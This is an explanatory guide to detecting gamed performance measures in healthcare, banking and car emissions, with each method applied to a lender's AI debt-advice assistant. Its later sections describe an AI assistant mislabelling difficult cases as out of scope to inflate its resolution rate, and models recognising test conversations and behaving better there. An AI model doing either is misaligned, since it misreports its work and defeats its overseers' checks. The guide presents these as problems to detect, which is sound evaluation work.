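| No threats or false statements about consequences | Constraint and release test | Good advice elsewhere can't make up for one |
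| Hand-over of customers in crisis | Reward on invented cases, release test on real ones | The reward must also count needless hand-overs, or the assistant could hand over everyone |
| Few customers leaving without help | Release test, in a limited trial | As a reward, it could lead the assistant to refer everyone elsewhere |
| Customer understanding two days later | Held-out check | Training on the quiz could teach the assistant to drill its answers |
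| Arrangements still on track after six months | Held-out check | It is the closest measure to the outcome |

Six-month results are the best measure, but they are more useful for checking whether the faster criteria were any good than for training. They arrive too slowly to guide most training, and they depend heavily on whether the customer keeps a job. An assistant could also improve them by steering the customers most likely to default away from making an arrangement.

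During training, the lender should save a version at regular intervals and have debt specialists compare its answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric. When the specialists start to prefer earlier versions, the lender should stop training, even if the reward is still rising. Because their preferences help choose the version, they can't also serve as an independent test of it, so the lender should not use the quiz or the six-month results to make that choice.

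## Detecting manipulation of records and exclusions

A firm or clinic can improve its measured result by changing the data without changing the service. Exclusions are the simplest way to do this. In the earlier example, 345 of the English practice's 460 eligible diabetes patients, or 75%, met the blood-sugar target. If the practice excludes 40 more of the patients who missed the target, its rate rises to 345 of 420, or 82%, without any change in patients' blood sugar.

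An honest doctor could make the same 40 changes. Some patients are rightly excluded because they are dying or refuse treatment, and a practice that goes through its records carefully may find people it should have excluded earlier. Changes to diagnosis codes and waiting lists can also have innocent explanations. An investigator has to show that the record changed and then test those explanations.

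### Patients removed from the count

In the early years of the QOF, doctors called these removals exception reporting. *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (Doran et al., 2006) examined the scheme's first year in England. The median practice excluded only 6% of patients, but 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. The exclusion rate was also the strongest predictor of a practice's reported achievement. Part of that link is arithmetic, because an exclusion raises reported achievement by the same amount whether or not it is justified. The paper did not establish whether practices with high exclusion rates excluded patients for sound clinical reasons or for the money.

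The payment formula offers a way to test this. Points stop rising at the upper threshold, so the practice at 75% earns nothing by removing another 40 patients. If a practice with 300 of 460 patients at the target (65.2%) removed 40 who were not, it would move to 300 of 420 (71.4%) and earn 2.6 more of the 17 points.

Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, compared exclusions at 916 Scottish practices with and without an incentive to exclude more patients. Practices that fell short of an indicator's upper threshold in the first year had this incentive in the second, when the price of a point rose from £70 to £124.60, while practices already above the threshold did not. Those that had fallen short excluded 8.55% of patients in the second year, compared with an estimated 7.25% without the incentive. The paper's abstract gives a lower estimate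 of the excess, 0.87% of patients, or about one exclusion in nine.

The main innocent explanation was that some practices have sicker or poorer patients, who are harder to treat and more likely to need excluding. The researchers therefore adjusted for illness, deprivation, ethnicity and rural location. They also compared each practice's exclusions across different indicators. A practice whose patients are harder to treat should exclude more of them on most indicators, whereas a practice that is gaming the indicators should do so mainly where it fell short. The journal version, *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (2010), reports that exclusion rates were higher where performance fell short, both within practices and between them.

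This is good evidence that practices responded to the financial incentive, but it can't show that any particular exclusion was wrong. Missing a threshold might also prompt an honest practice to tidy its records.

The gaming was small compared with the treatment practices provided for no reward. In the second year, practices above the thresholds could have treated nearly 12% fewer patients without losing income. Exclusions also reduce doctors' incentive to turn away difficult patients, at a cost of about 1.5% of the programme's budget, according to a later study by Doran's group summarised in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception reporting improves pay performance benefits*.

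Excluded patients may still need attention. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review, reports that they were slightly more likely to be older, less affluent and ill with several conditions, and more likely to die in the following year. This pattern could arise because doctors were sparing frail people unsuitable treatment or because they were giving up on the hardest cases.

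### Deaths that the records made expected

A hospital can lower its ratio of actual to expected deaths by recording its patients as sicker. In the ratios published by the company Dr Foster, a code for palliative care raised the number of expected deaths considerably. National guidance widened the use of that code in March 2007.

Brian Jarman, a founder of the academic unit behind these ratios, noticed that palliative coding rose steeply at three West Midlands hospital trusts between the first and third quarters of 2008. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reported his figures in 2011: about 30% at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at George Eliot and 78% at Walsall, apparently as shares of patients who died. Jarman noted that the increases came a year after the new guidance but just after the regulator announced an investigation into Mid Staffordshire, and he alleged a "concerted effort".

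Other figures from Mid Staffordshire looked odd. Hawkes (2010), in *Patient coding and the ratings game*, found that its reported death ratio for broken hips was 19.87, against a national average of 100. Dr Foster's guide ranked it among the ten best trusts for quality of care in the same year that the regulator said the trust urgently needed to improve.

The public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire examined the allegation in a chapter called *Mortality statistics*. Walsall had a convincing innocent explanation. It had reviewed its coding in 2007, found that it was underusing the palliative care code, and told its coders to correct this. The coders misread the instruction and applied the code to patients who should not have had it. At Mid Staffordshire, a new coding manager had started to code every death personally and said she wanted the records to be accurate.

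She said that some patients with broken hips later developed a long pneumonia, which then became the main diagnosis. The number of cases with a broken hip as the main diagnosis fell by 70% in a year, and the death ratio for that group fell from 259 to 93. As an analyst at the regulator observed, the deaths of recoded patients still have to appear under another diagnosis, so an investigator can look for the group whose deaths went up.

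The inquiry found no dishonest manipulation and no coordination between the trusts. But it concluded that gaming was possible, that a good ratio offered little reassurance without independent validation, and that hospital data needed regular outside audits.

England's official mortality indicator now makes no adjustment for palliative care, because trusts record it so differently. NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) instead publishes each trust's coding rate alongside the indicator. Leaving out the adjustment removes the incentive to overuse the code, but a hospital that cares for many dying patients will look worse than it is.

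### Veterans who were not on the list

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) set a goal of seeing new patients within 14 days and wrote it into employees' performance contracts. In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments at its Phoenix hospital. Inspectors reviewed appointment records, more than a million emails and the files of 3,409 patients.

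The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) found about 1,400 veterans on the official electronic waiting list and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. Of 79 staff involved in scheduling, 28 described printing or receiving patients' details on paper, which sat in desks for days or weeks. Thirty said they had entered the wrong date for when the veteran wanted to be seen, so that the wait appeared as zero days. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of over 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

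To measure the true waits, the inspectors randomly sampled completed appointments and looked for the earliest sign that each veteran had wanted care. NBC News' *VA Report Confirms Allegations at Phoenix Hospital* gives the average wait for a first appointment from the inspectors' interim report in May.

| Measure | Hospital's figure | Inspectors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care appointments within 7 days of the desired date | 86% | 59% |
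| New patients seen within 14 days | 50% | 16% |
| Average wait for a first primary care appointment | 24 days | 115 days |

Even the inspectors' figures leave out everyone who was still waiting. The interim report identified 1,700 veterans who were not on the waiting list, and Phoenix New Times' *VA Audit* quotes a statement that their official wait "has not started".

Some of the hospital's improvement was real. In late 2012 its estimated wait for a new patient appointment fell from 231 days to about 129, because staff moved people with distant appointments into earlier ones. The next large fall, from 111 days to about 18, came in early 2013 while schedulers were holding back requests. The hospital had little basis for claiming ignorance of the rules, because regional reviews in January 2012 and May 2013 had already found that it broke them, and the inspectors concluded that its executives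 knew.

The whistleblower's most serious claim was harder to establish. The inspectors found 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not conclusively say that late care had caused the deaths. They also opened investigations at 93 VA sites and found similar manipulation across the country. The department removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts.

### Diagnoses that raise the payment

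Medicare Advantage lets older Americans receive their public health insurance through private insurers. The government pays an insurer more for patients with higher risk scores, which depend on recorded diagnoses. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that these scores will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. The government cuts all the insurers' scores by 5.9%, which leaves an excess of about 4% (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04). MedPAC estimates that this remaining excess will cost $22 billion.

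One innocent explanation for the gap is that insurers record real illnesses more completely than doctors in traditional Medicare do. MedPAC accepts that this is part of the cause and that the available data can't separate it from fraud. The size of the gap is also disputed. In *MedPAC*, a memo from an industry group, Buck (2026) cites an analysis in which leaders of the federal agency that runs Medicare put the difference at only 1.5% to 2%.

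Insurers vary widely around these averages. In 2024, eight organisations had scores more than 20% above the traditional level, while 16% of patients were in plans whose excess was smaller than the standard cut. A uniform cut therefore penalises the insurers that code least and leaves the heaviest coders with a large excess. A revised risk model has done more to narrow the gap, and MedPAC estimates that it reduced the excess by 2.9 percentage points in each year from 2024 to 2026.

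AI documentation tools have made it harder to tell honest coding from inflated coding. An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. At Riverside Health in Virginia, clinicians using one recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise risk scores, according to Digital Health Insights. The publication also reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, could not tell whether higher billing reflected more services, more accurate coding or overstatement, and called for randomised studies. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* quotes the view that doctors had previously coded too little, partly because they feared accusations of fraud.

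Studies of AI-drafted notes suggest that the drafts could either lower or raise the number of recorded diagnoses. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) summarises a trial in which reviewers checked 356 AI-drafted notes and found that omissions were the most common error, which would lower the number. But HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026) describes a study of 62,811 note sections in which clinicians added words of doubt to the drafts more often than they removed them. American rules don't allow an outpatient clinic to code a suspected diagnosis for risk adjustment. If a draft turns "possible heart failure" into "heart failure" and nobody corrects it, the record gains a diagnosis that raises payment. An auditor can't detect this by counting diagnoses and needs to compare the note with a recording of the visit.

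HCC Buddy's *OIG's first MA compliance guidance since 1999 names AI EHR prompts* (2026) describes guidance that the US health department's inspector general issued in February 2026. The guidance lists AI-generated prompts that add unsupported diagnoses as an example of fraud and abuse. It also warns against reviews of patient charts that add missing diagnoses but leave unsupported ones in place. Such reviews raise payments to the insurer even if it invents no diagnoses, because they correct only the mistakes that cost it money.

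### Checking the records

The easiest check is to recalculate the result with the excluded cases put back. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* did this for blood pressure targets by dividing by everyone on the disease register. Calculated this way, the diabetes practice's result stays at 69% when it removes the extra 40 patients. A supervisor can also track exclusion rates from year to year, and should do so separately for each indicator because normal rates differ widely. In the Scottish data, they ranged from 0.7% for advice on smoking to 27.6% for a heart drug that many patients can't take.

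An outlier chart shows which exclusion rates are too far from the average for chance to explain. If practices exclude 6% of patients on average, the standard deviation for a practice with 500 patients is

√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0106, or 1.06 percentage points

Analysts often set the control limits three standard deviations above and below the average, which here means 2.8% and 9.2%. With 40 exclusions (8%) the practice is inside the limits, and with 80 (16%) it is far outside them. For a practice with only 100 patients, the upper limit is 13.1%, because chance affects the rate more when there are fewer patients.

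These limits assume that practices differ only by chance. A practice next to a hospice will have more valid exclusions, so analysts should compare it with similar practices or widen the limits. Charting a ratio's numerator and denominator separately also helps. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) did this for a hospital trust whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Actual deaths had been stable, so investigators needed to examine the expected deaths and the coding used to calculate them.

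Comparison with an independent source is stronger evidence, provided the organisation under examination doesn't control that source. A bank's complaint figures can be set against the number of its customers who go to an ombudsman. If no such source exists, someone has to audit the records:

1. Draw one random sample from the cases counted as successes and another from the excluded cases. The organisation should not choose them.
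2. Give reviewers the original evidence, such as letters, recordings or test results, without the label that the organisation applied.
3. Have them classify each case by the written definition, and compare their answers with the labels.
4. Count the errors that helped the reported result separately from those that hurt it.
5. Apply the error rates to all the cases and recalculate the result.

Careless errors should make an organisation's results look worse about as often as they make them look better. If 28 of 30 errors favour the organisation, something other than carelessness is skewing them, though it may be a badly worded instruction like Walsall's rather than manipulation.

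Whistleblowers can report things that nobody thought to record. The Phoenix hospital counted a veteran's wait from the day an appointment was created. In July 2013, seven months before the public allegation, an analyst there emailed colleagues to object that veterans were waiting 6 to 20 weeks before that day. The message reached the hospital's director. An internal ethics review agreed that staff should see the number of veterans on the waiting list as well as the successes, but the hospital did not publish it. A supervisor therefore needs a way to receive reports that bypasses the managers whose results are in question, and should check those reports as carefully as official figures.

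### How often a flag is right

Suppose a supervisor screens 1,000 firms, of which 50 are gaming their records. The screen catches 80% of the gaming firms and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones:

- gaming firms flagged: 0.80 × 50 = 40
- honest firms flagged: 0.10 × 950 = 95
- total flagged: 135

Only 40 of the 135 flagged firms (30%) are gaming the standard. A supervisor that fined every flagged firm would punish more than two honest firms for each guilty one. It would also miss 10 guilty firms among the 865 it cleared.

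A second check makes accusations much more reliable. If an audit of the 135 flagged firms is as accurate as the screen and makes independent mistakes, it will confirm about 32 gaming firms and wrongly confirm 9 or 10 honest ones, so about 77% of the remaining accusations will be right. But two statistical screens are unlikely to be independent, because a hospital with unusually sick patients may stand out on both. Reading the original records is a better second check because it can show why the hospital stands out.

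Alerts need to be investigated even when many of them are false alarms. When the regulator asked about Mid Staffordshire's mortality alerts in January 2008, a manager at the regional health authority wanted it to justify using a method that would produce so many false positives. He was right about the statistics, but the authority had spent months on coding and other technical issues and had done little to examine the care, which was very poor. The regulator's chief executive later told the inquiry that the figures had raised questions that needed answers, but had never been grounds for condemning the hospital.

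### When an AI system keeps its own records

The lender's missed-payments assistant could write a summary of each conversation, mark the case as resolved, and decide which cases are out of scope. If the lender scores it on the share of in-scope cases it resolves, the assistant can raise its score by labeling difficult conversations as out of scope. Training on that score would reinforce the habit even if the assistant had no intention to deceive.

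The lender should take its basic facts from systems that the assistant can't edit, such as the app's server, which can store every message, and the loan system, which can store every payment. Reviewers can compare a sample of the assistant's summaries with the full conversations, counting favourable and unfavourable errors separately. If the assistant writes in its summary that the customer "confirmed the payment is affordable" when she wrote "I suppose so", it has made much the same error as the AI scribe that left out "possible".

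Labels such as "resolved" need evidence from after the conversation. A customer who stops replying may have got what she wanted or may have given up, and the assistant can't tell which from her silence. The lender can phone a random sample of these customers and compare the labels with its figures on repeat contact and arrears.

Auditors can check cases labeled out of scope the same way they check excluded patients. Suppose the assistant has 5,000 conversations, labels 1,000 out of scope, and resolves 3,600 of the other 4,000, or 90%. Reviewers read 100 of the 1,000 and decide that 20 belonged in scope. That suggests about 200 conversations were wrongly excluded, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 130 to 290. If the assistant resolved none of those 200, its true rate is 3,600 out of 4,200, or about 86%. The reviewers should be people, or at least a different model, because a copy of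 the assistant would probably make the same mistakes.

The lender should also chart the out-of-scope rate for every version, since one update can change how the assistant labels all its conversations. With 5,000 conversations a month and a usual rate of 20%, the control limits are about 1.7 percentage points above and below that rate, so a jump to 26% after an update would be well outside them. A change in customers that month could also explain the jump. To check, the lender can give the old and new versions the same 500 stored conversations and compare the labels, whereas a hospital can't treat last year's patients again. If the new version excludes many more of the conversations, the customers aren't the cause, and debt specialists can read those on which the versions disagree to decide which was right.

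The staff who take over conversations will often notice wrong labels before the errors show up in any chart. These staff need a way to report the errors to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the resolution rate.

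## Detecting behaviour that improves only where it is measured

A firm can keep accurate records and still game a standard. It can improve just enough to meet a limit, only on the task being measured, or only during tests. An audit of the records won't reveal this, because a patient recorded as leaving on time did leave on time, and a car recorded as passing a test did pass. To detect it, someone has to look at cases the standard doesn't measure, or at how results cluster around its limit.

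### England's four-hour target

From the early 2000s, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government set the target at 98% of patients in December 2004 and lowered it to 95% in November 2010. Managers who kept missing it risked their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in any week was fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Departments installed software that tracked every patient, and in one department a patient's name turned bright red on the whiteboard after three hours.

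According to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using them. To achieve this, the paper says, some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when performance counted. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours. Under a related target, which gave hospitals 12 hours to find an emergency patient a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

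These tactics differ in how much harm they do. Extra staff probably improved care for the patients who came that week, although the figures then didn't represent the hospital's performance during the rest of the year. Holding a patient in an ambulance delayed that patient's care and kept the ambulance from the next emergency.

In 2004/05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. People misjudge how long they have waited, so the survey isn't exact either. Bevan and Hood could not establish how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data.

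### Counting the excess near a limit

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving rose sharply just before four hours. Data from a large American hospital showed no such spike. To measure the effect, the researchers used a bunching test, which economists developed to study how people adjust their incomes around tax thresholds:

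1. Sort the visits into ten-minute groups by length, and count each group.
2. Set aside the range that the limit may have affected, here 180 to 400 minutes.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining counts and extend it across the gap, to estimate what the counts would have been without the limit.
4. Count how many more patients than the curve predicts left before the limit, and how many fewer left after it. Adjust the upper end of the range until the two numbers match, since the target should move patients from one side to the other without adding any.

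The lender from earlier sections could run the same test on its missed-payments assistant, which has a 15-minute threshold for getting customers in crisis to trained staff. The lender could fit a curve to the hand-overs that took less than 12 minutes or more than 20, then compare that curve with the hand-overs in between.

| Minute in which the customer reached staff | Expected from the curve | Actual | Difference |
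|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| 14th | 38 | 60 | +22 |
| 15th | 36 | 94 | +58 |
| 16th | 34 | 4 | −30 |
| 17th | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| 18th | 30 | 12 | −18 |
| 19th | 28 | 16 | −12 |
| 20th | 26 | 20 | −6 |

There are 90 more hand-overs than expected before the limit and 90 fewer after it, so the limit seems to have caused about 90 customers to be handed over earlier. Chance would rarely change a count of 36 by more than about 12, so it can't explain the spike in the 15th minute.

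The test shows how many customers moved, but not what happened to them. Staff may have hurried to help them, or may have answered and immediately put them on hold. Falsely recorded times would also produce a spike. Gruber and colleagues checked for this by looking at the last digit of each recorded wait. If nobody adjusts the times, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often, and the digits suggested that hospitals had miscoded less than 1% of records. Many hospitals had also narrowly missed the target and paid fines that they could have avoided by altering a few recorded times.

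Some spikes are not caused by gaming. A shift might end at that minute, or software might transfer every waiting call automatically. The lender could test whether the limit is responsible by moving it to 12 minutes for a month. If the spike moves too, the limit is the cause.

A bunching test takes little work if a computer already records exact figures. It works only where a limit applies to a continuous quantity, and it misses any change that affects all cases equally. For the assistant, payments are another good thing to test. The software caps each payment at the customer's spare income, so a large cluster of payments within £1 of that cap would suggest that the assistant is aiming for the limit instead of working out what each customer can manage.

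### Shorter waits and fewer deaths

The four-hour target shortened visits by 21 minutes on average (8%) for patients within the affected range. Patients whose visits it brought under the limit left 59 minutes sooner. Doctors also changed their decisions to meet the target. The share of patients they admitted was 4.6 percentage points higher than expected, a rise of 12%, and patients had slightly more tests. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or time in hospital, so many were probably made only to meet the target. They still raised the government's spending on inpatient care by about $126 per patient.

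Yet after allowing for a change in the mix of patients, Gruber and colleagues found that fewer died. People who stay longer tend to be sicker, so if some of them left before the limit instead, the death rate among patients leaving before it would rise even if care stayed the same. The researchers therefore estimated what the death rate would have been with the new mix of patients and no change in care. The actual 30-day death rate among affected patients was 0.4 percentage points (14%) lower than this estimate. The one-year rate was only 3% lower.

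The researchers then asked whether the benefit came from shorter waits or from extra admissions. For the most serious diagnoses, the target cut waits by more than average but raised admissions by no more than average, and deaths fell the most. When the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions than on other days, but deaths fell by about the same amount. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits saved lives.

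This is strong evidence, but it depends on some assumptions. No reliable data on waits exist from before the target, so the fitted curve has to serve as the estimate of what waits would have been without it. The method also assumes that the patients doctors moved were similar to the late patients they didn't move. The two groups matched on age and the share arriving by ambulance, but the moved patients had slightly worse health histories, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The data also start when a patient enters the department, so they leave out time spent in an ambulance outside.

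A supervisor who scrapped the target on seeing the spike could have caused deaths. Similarly, the lender should find out how its 90 customers fared before it decides that the 15-minute limit is harmful. It could compare them with customers who reached staff well within the limit, and check how long the conversations lasted, whether the customers had to call back and whether they were still in crisis a month later.

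### Cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the American emissions test because their software detected when a test was under way. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Laboratory tests followed a fixed procedure, so these inputs identified them reliably. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the full emissions controls came on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

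The cars were clean in the laboratory, so a more precise laboratory instrument would not have helped. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, drove three diesel cars on various road routes in the United States with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times that level, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The university received only about $69,000 for the project, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software, according to Yacobucci (2015).

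The road tests gave regulators a discrepancy to ask about, but they did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, since hills, cold weather or a faulty part can also raise emissions. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen then admitted to using a separate calibration for tests.

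Three cars were enough to detect the difference between road and laboratory emissions because it was so large. If the cars had emitted only 10% more on the road, the researchers would have needed many more cars to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation in traffic and weather.

### Mystery shopping at the banks

Between March and September 2012, a market research company sent volunteers to six large British banks and building societies to ask for advice on investing £30,000 to £40,000. The volunteers had no script beyond that request. They answered the advisers' questions about their own finances, recorded every meeting and stopped before buying anything. They didn't know that the FSA had commissioned the work.

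The FSA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) covers 231 of these visits. The advice was unsuitable in 11% of them. In another 15%, the adviser had not gathered enough information for anyone to judge whether the advice was suitable. One customer had about £9,000 of credit card debt and was making only the minimum payments, but the adviser recommended investing instead of paying off the card.

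The recordings showed reviewers things they could not have learned from the banks' files. One adviser entered a 20-year investment term so that the bank's software would allow a riskier fund, but told the customer that the money would be available after three years. A reviewer with only the file would have thought the customer planned to invest for 20 years.

Mystery shopping takes a lot of work because each visit could involve several meetings, and FSA staff then had to assess the recordings and documents. With 231 visits, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsuitable advice runs from about 7% to 15%. An average of 38 visits per firm allows only a rough ranking of firms. If a quarter of one firm's visits went badly, its true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 40%.

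The results also depend on who the shoppers are and what they ask for. The company excluded people with more than £15,000 of unsecured debt, because advisers might only have told them to pay it off. Only a tenth of the shoppers wanted their money back within three to four years. Most of those visits ended in unsuitable advice, and they probably accounted for about half of all the unsuitable recommendations, so a different mix of requests would have changed the headline figure. Because nobody bought anything, the exercise could not show how the banks treated customers after a sale.

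According to FSA figures released with the review, the regulator had last published mystery shopping results in September 2008, when it covered payment protection insurance. In *More transparency needed to break the cycle of bank misselling says Panel* (2013), the Financial Services Consumer Panel objected that earlier reviews of investment advice had found similar problems, and called on the regulator to name the firms.

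One of the firms was Santander UK, which the FCA fined £12.4 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) lets us compare several checks on the bank's advice.

| Check | Sample | Suitable | Unsuitable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants' review of files, 2011 | 50 sales | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Santander's own mystery shopping, 2011–12 | 66 visits | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Regulator's mystery shopping, 2012 | Part of the 231 visits | 63% | 11% | 26% |
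| Santander's compliance review of files, 2012 | A sample of sales | 65% | 5% | 30% |

In all four checks, roughly a third or more of the advice was unsuitable or of unclear quality. The file reviews covered only one range of products, but their results were close to those from mystery shopping, so mystery shopping isn't always necessary. Its advantage is that it still works when advisers have tidied the files.

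The figures that Santander routinely monitored showed no problems. Complaints were low, perhaps partly because share prices had risen since 2010 and few customers had lost money. In August 2011, Santander told the regulator that its sales tools worked well for "the great majority of customers", although the consultants had found only 58% of the sampled sales clearly suitable. Santander also never combined the results of its own mystery shopping for senior managers, and unexpected tests are of little use if the results stay with the people who ran them.

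### Outside reviewers, surprise visits and the Ombudsman

When the FCA has concerns about a firm, it can use section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act to require a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA decides what the review covers, and the firm pays. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* records 31 such reviews in the year, of which 12 were about financial crime and only three were mainly about the conduct of business.

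The 19 reviews completed that year cost an average of £2.5 million, though costs vary widely. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) reports that three of the reviews cost about £625,000 in total. But a reviewer can study the firm's systems and data in far more detail than any shopper could.

However, the firm knows about the review and can behave better until it ends. The firm also chose the reviewer in 26 of the 31 cases, and in all eight that the FCA commissioned between April and June 2026. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* explains that the FCA must approve the choice and can appoint its own reviewer instead. This safeguard is useful, but a consultancy that hopes other firms will hire it still has some reason to be lenient.

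An unannounced inspection gives the firm no time to prepare. Bevan and Hood recommend combining random visits with statistics, partly because staff talk to inspectors. In research they cite on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from staff. But each visit needs trained people and covers only one ordinary day. If a serious failure happens on one day in 50, a one-day visit has a 2% chance of coinciding with it.

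A supervisor can also compare what a firm says about itself with decisions by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Suppose a lender has rejected 1,000 complaints from customers in arrears and reports that it treats nearly all such customers fairly. Fifty of those who complained go to the Ombudsman, which upholds 30 of their complaints. The supervisor now has 30 detailed accounts of how the lender went wrong, but it can't conclude that 60% of the 1,000 rejections were wrong, because the customers who persisted may have had unusually strong cases.

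This comparison takes few resources, but the decisions can arrive long after the harm. It also misses customers who don't know that anything went wrong, as many of Santander's probably didn't. If the firm's file is inaccurate, it may mislead the Ombudsman too. The FSA worried that inaccurate files could mislead the banks' own complaints teams in the same way.

### Testing an assistant as customers use it

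Developers of language models have reported that their models sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently. If training rewards careful answers mainly in conversations that look like tests, a model may learn to be careful in those and less careful elsewhere, without any intention to deceive.

The lender can adapt each of the checks on firms to its assistant.

| Check on a firm | Version for the assistant | Main cost | What it misses |
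|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching test | Plot payments and hand-over times around their limits | Storing exact figures | Failures that involve no limit |
| Road test | Compare real conversations with test conversations | Specialists' reading time, and care with customers' privacy | Small differences |
| Mystery shopping | Invented customers with accounts in the live app | Staff time spent on false hand-overs | Results that take months to appear |
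| Skilled-person review | An outside evaluator who can run the model and read its logs | Fees, and secure access | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Unannounced inspection | Tests through ordinary accounts at random times | A steady supply of new accounts | Rare failures |
| Ombudsman comparison | A rerun of the conversation behind each upheld complaint | Very little | Customers who never complain |

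The lender should keep its test cases secret until it retires them. Bevan and Hood argue that publishing an exact measure encourages gaming, and that monitoring should include some uncertainty. For example, drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Similarly, the lender can publish its criteria and explain how it chooses cases without revealing the cases.

The lender can also check whether the assistant does better on the cases in use than on similar cases it hasn't been tested on. Suppose the lender writes 600 cases and locks away a random 300. A year later, the assistant passes 98% of the cases in use and 88% of the locked ones. Because the split was random, the locked cases could be harder only by chance, which would very rarely produce a gap of 10 percentage points. Someone has probably tuned the assistant to the cases in use, perhaps without meaning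 to. The lender then needs new locked cases, because running the old ones on a supplier's computers may have exposed them.

A test case can look like a test even if it has been kept secret. Invented customers tend to spell well, owe round sums and mention their crisis in the first message. To find such clues, the lender can mix 100 test conversations with 100 real ones and ask people to label each as test or real. Guessing would produce about 100 correct answers and rarely more than 114. If people get 140 right, they can probably explain which clues they used. Even if they do no better than guessing, the assistant may still detect a difference that they missed.

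A more direct method is to change only the clues that a conversation is a test. The lender could take a stored conversation in which the customer is in crisis, change her name to "Test User" and her debt to exactly £1,000, and run both versions 100 times. If the assistant hands her to staff 96 times with the clues and 80 times without them, it is responding to the clues. Removing personal details from real conversations can also introduce clues, so the lender should replace names and addresses with realistic ones instead of blanking them out.

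The lender should also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in deployment. Suppose the assistant fails seriously in 1% of test conversations, and debt specialists read 50 real ones. They have less than a 2% chance of finding three or more failures if the real failure rate is also 1%, but about a 99% chance if it is 15%. A small sample can therefore reveal a difference as large as Volkswagen's. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 test conversations and 2,300 real ones.

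An assistant may do worse in real conversations than in tests because it recognises the tests, or because real customers raise problems that the test writers didn't think of. To find out which, the lender can replay the failed conversations in its test set-up, up to the message before the failure, and have the assistant answer again. If it fails again, the test cases were probably too easy. If it answers well every time, something about the test set-up is changing its behaviour.

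Unmeasured tasks close to the measured ones need checking too. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The lender measures what happens when a customer in arrears mentions a crisis, but it may not be measuring what happens when a daughter writes on behalf of her father, when a customer returns a week later with the same problem, or when someone who hasn't yet missed a payment asks for help.

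Every few months, specialists could choose some of these neighbouring tasks at random and compare the assistant's new and old versions on them. If scores have risen on the measured tasks but fallen on the neighbouring ones, training may have made the assistant worse overall. If the lender adds a neglected task to its criteria, the specialists need a different one for the next check.

### What is easier to inspect than a firm, and what is harder

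The FSA allowed each of its mystery shoppers to visit a firm only once. A lender can send the same invented customer to the same version of its assistant a thousand times, and the assistant will have no memory of earlier conversations as long as each one starts afresh. The lender can also change one fact about the customer and nothing else, which no mystery shopper could do with a human adviser. If it keeps a copy of each version and the Ombudsman upholds a complaint two years later, it can rerun the conversation 100 times with the version involved and find out whether the failure is rare or happens in a third of cases.

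A copy of the assistant is only useful if it matches what customers used. The supplier may update the model, or the lender may change the system prompt. The assistant may also have access to less account data in a test than it does in the app. The lender should record the model version, the instructions and the available data for every conversation. It may also need a contract that stops the supplier from changing the model without notice.

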